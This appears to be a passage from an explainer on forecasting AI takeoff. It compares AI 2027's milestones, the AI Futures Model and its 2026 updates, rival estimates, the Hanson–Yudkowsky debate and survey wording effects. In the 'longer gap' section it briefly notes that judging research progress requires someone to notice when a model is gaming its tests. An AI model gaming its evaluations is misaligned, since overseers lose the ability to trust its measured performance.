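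The best-known forecast of this kind is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It has four milestones:

- a superhuman coder, which far outperforms an AI company's human programmers;
- a superhuman AI researcher, which also has superhuman research taste;
- a superintelligent AI researcher, whose research taste is much better than any human's;
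- superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

For each step, the team estimated how long the company's human researchers would need on their own, then divided that by how much AI would speed them up. As Lifland roughly remembers it, people would have needed three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and AI made them five times as fast, so the step took 0.6 years. In the scenario, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

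In the last step, research ability turns into ability at everything else. The calculation treats this step like the others, as more AI research for the company to do. The speed-up covers AI research as a whole, so it can allow for slow experiments inside the company, but it doesn't cover time spent waiting for results in other fields, such as from hospitals and courts.

Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of how long people would need were the weakest part of the method. The calculation also assumed no new chips, which would tend to make the forecast too slow. The scenario's superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, and robots that build more robots transform industry in 2028, so its date for superintelligence doesn't work as E for a list that includes plumbing.

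The scenario was faster than most of its authors expected, because they chose 2027 as the single most likely year and their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

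### The AI Futures Model

The project's December 2025 model uses these milestones.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the human programmers at an AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace all its human researchers, with taste equal to the best of them |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat its best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
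| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three concern AI research, and SAR corresponds closely to R. The model calculates the last two from the AI's skill at AI research, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project itself calls very rough. The model doesn't separately estimate how long a system would take to learn law or medicine.

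The precise definition of TED-AI is also looser than the one in the table. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any tenth of these jobs at once using half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do them all at the same time.

A system that had never seen a tax return could therefore qualify if it could master tax work within the three months. Qualifying depends partly on learning speed, with B equal to three months, so TED-AI could arrive some time before E even if the list contains only desk jobs, and years before E if it includes manual work.

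In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance in less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out automated chip-making and automation in the wider economy, and because researchers could switch to methods that need fewer experiments requiring a lot of computing power.

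The model's forecast for the automation of coding was three to five years later than the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. The largest part of the change came from correcting how AI's help with research was modeled. In the earlier model, AI that doubled researchers' speed would double the rate of progress indefinitely, even as good ideas became harder to find.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier again in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added a new way to predict automated coding from how much AI was already speeding up programmers.

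Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected.

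All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Publishing two forecasts is better than publishing one date for "AGI" because readers can see that the authors are less sure about broad expertise than about AI research.

Lifland and colleagues also have stronger evidence for SAR. Extending recent trends puts SAR in July or September 2027 based on research taste, late 2027 based on how many research tasks Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 based on staff's self-reported productivity. None of these trends covers medicine or law. To forecast beyond SAR, Lifland and colleagues use the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate.

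In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a TED-AI would follow soon after a SAR because people could use the SAR, which takes over only AI research, to build better systems. (He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.) The argument is reasonable for desk jobs with good records or quick feedback. It is much weaker for jobs that nobody has recorded, where a better learner would still need real experience, as Reed argues.

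### Forecasts with a longer gap

In *AI Takeoff*, the online writer ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's November model and got a much later date for TED-AI by dividing research taste into two skills. The first is predicting whether an idea that works in a small experiment will also work in a full-sized model. The second is judging whether a higher test score means the AI will be more useful. AI can practise the first because researchers eventually run the full-sized model and see whether the prediction was right. The second is harder to practise because it requires real-world trials and someone to notice when a model is gaming its tests.

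In the project's model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is the gap between an average researcher and about the best in 700. ronbodkin assumed only half a standard deviation for the skill that is harder to practise, which is the gap between an average researcher and one in the top third. This change moves the model's prediction for TED-AI from June 2027, close to the project's own median of July 2027, to February 2029.

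Changing one uncertain number therefore moves the forecast date by 20 months. The half a standard deviation is also a guess, and nobody has measured it well. The extra delay comes entirely from AI research being harder to automate. If nursing or contract negotiation takes a long time to learn for other reasons, that time would add to the delay.

A commenter in the discussion *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) likewise expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later.

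Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer gap still. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a shop with a vast range of video games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently doesn't expect a system that can master any video game to be doing every job soon afterwards.

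### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, long before language models, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else far behind within weeks or even hours. Much of the debate was about whether broad ability comes from a better learner or from accumulated content.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how to learn and reason would matter most. An AI built on them could acquire the content by itself, so E would follow soon after L.

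Hanson thought broad ability came mainly from a huge stock of knowledge and tools that many people had built up over time. He cited Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had concluded from his own program that AIs learned slowly mostly because they knew so little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, which Hanson admired, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. On this view, what a system can learn depends heavily on what it already knows, so reach and breadth grow together, and there might never be a system that could learn everything but knew very little.

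AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, gave them new evidence to argue about. It learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this supported his side, since a fairly simple design had done without centuries of human Go knowledge. He added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

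Hanson was not persuaded, because he saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool that beat people at particular tasks. Computer scientists had long had such tools, for example for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and a handful of them had never been enough to produce human-level AI.

Both had a point. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program doesn't need human knowledge if it can generate its own experience. But Go is ideal for this, because a program can simulate the game exactly and compute the winner as soon as it ends.

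Each side can also cite language models as evidence. In Hanson's favour, the models became broad by absorbing an enormous stock of human writing, and the early ones mostly imitated it. Progress also took huge amounts of computing power, whose importance Yudkowsky had underrated. In Yudkowsky's favour, one general learning method absorbed all of that knowledge, whereas Lenat's staff had to type theirs in. Much the same design also works for images. Developers also still train many new models from scratch, although Hanson had expected AI systems to trade a lot of content with each other. People who have revisited the debate disagree about who did better, and even about whether human content proved important.

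Evidence from the newest models doesn't settle the question either. They learn unfamiliar games very quickly, which suggests that they are better learners, but Hanson could attribute their speed to the immense amount of text they were trained on first.

A forecaster can still use the debate by asking which case each remaining domain resembles. A system can learn as language models did if there are plenty of records, or as AlphaGo Zero did if there is a reliable simulator. For a domain with neither, such as running a restaurant, the forecaster can infer little from these successes about how long learning would take.

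### How wording changed the answers in a survey

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The combined forecasts put the chance at 50% by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

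An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, not when employers would adopt it. The date for occupations should therefore have been no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of short exercises, while people asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a head teacher dealing with a week's worth of problems. The AI Futures Project points out that answers in the same survey also depended heavily on whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability, or gave a probability and asked for a year.

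The two forecasts had also come forward by 13 and 48 years in a single year, since a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. The survey's dates are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the wording is still a good reason to ask people about L and E separately.

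A single date for AGI can also hide a disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. In a survey that asks only about AGI, they will appear to agree with Kokotajlo.

### Common errors

A system that can learn anything may still take years to learn everything, though people often mistakenly assume it will do so soon. In the last row of the worked example, the system can learn every domain from the start but still takes about 11 years to learn them all, because one domain is slow.

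The opposite error is to infer from a lack of breadth that takeoff must be far away. A year into the worked example, the system may be expert only in AI research, one of 1,000 domains. Counting domains would put it at 0.1% finished, though it is more than halfway through the 1.74 years. Critics often point out that an AI which does brilliant research can't run a shop. Such an AI might still build another system that can, even if it could never learn to do so itself.

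Forecasters also go wrong by changing a definition between the start date and the end date, which is easy to do by accident with the AI Futures Project's milestones. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* had to match a company's whole programming staff even if every programmer became as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The automated coder in the newer model only has to replace the staff as they are, so it will arrive earlier, and a takeoff measured from it will be longer even if the dates of the actual events don't change. The newer SAR is easier to reach than the old one for a similar reason.

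The end date can change meaning too, for example if someone measures takeoff from when AI can learn any desk job to when machines do all paid work. A forecaster can avoid this by writing the list of domains and the standard next to both dates, and recalculating the earlier date whenever the list or the standard changes.
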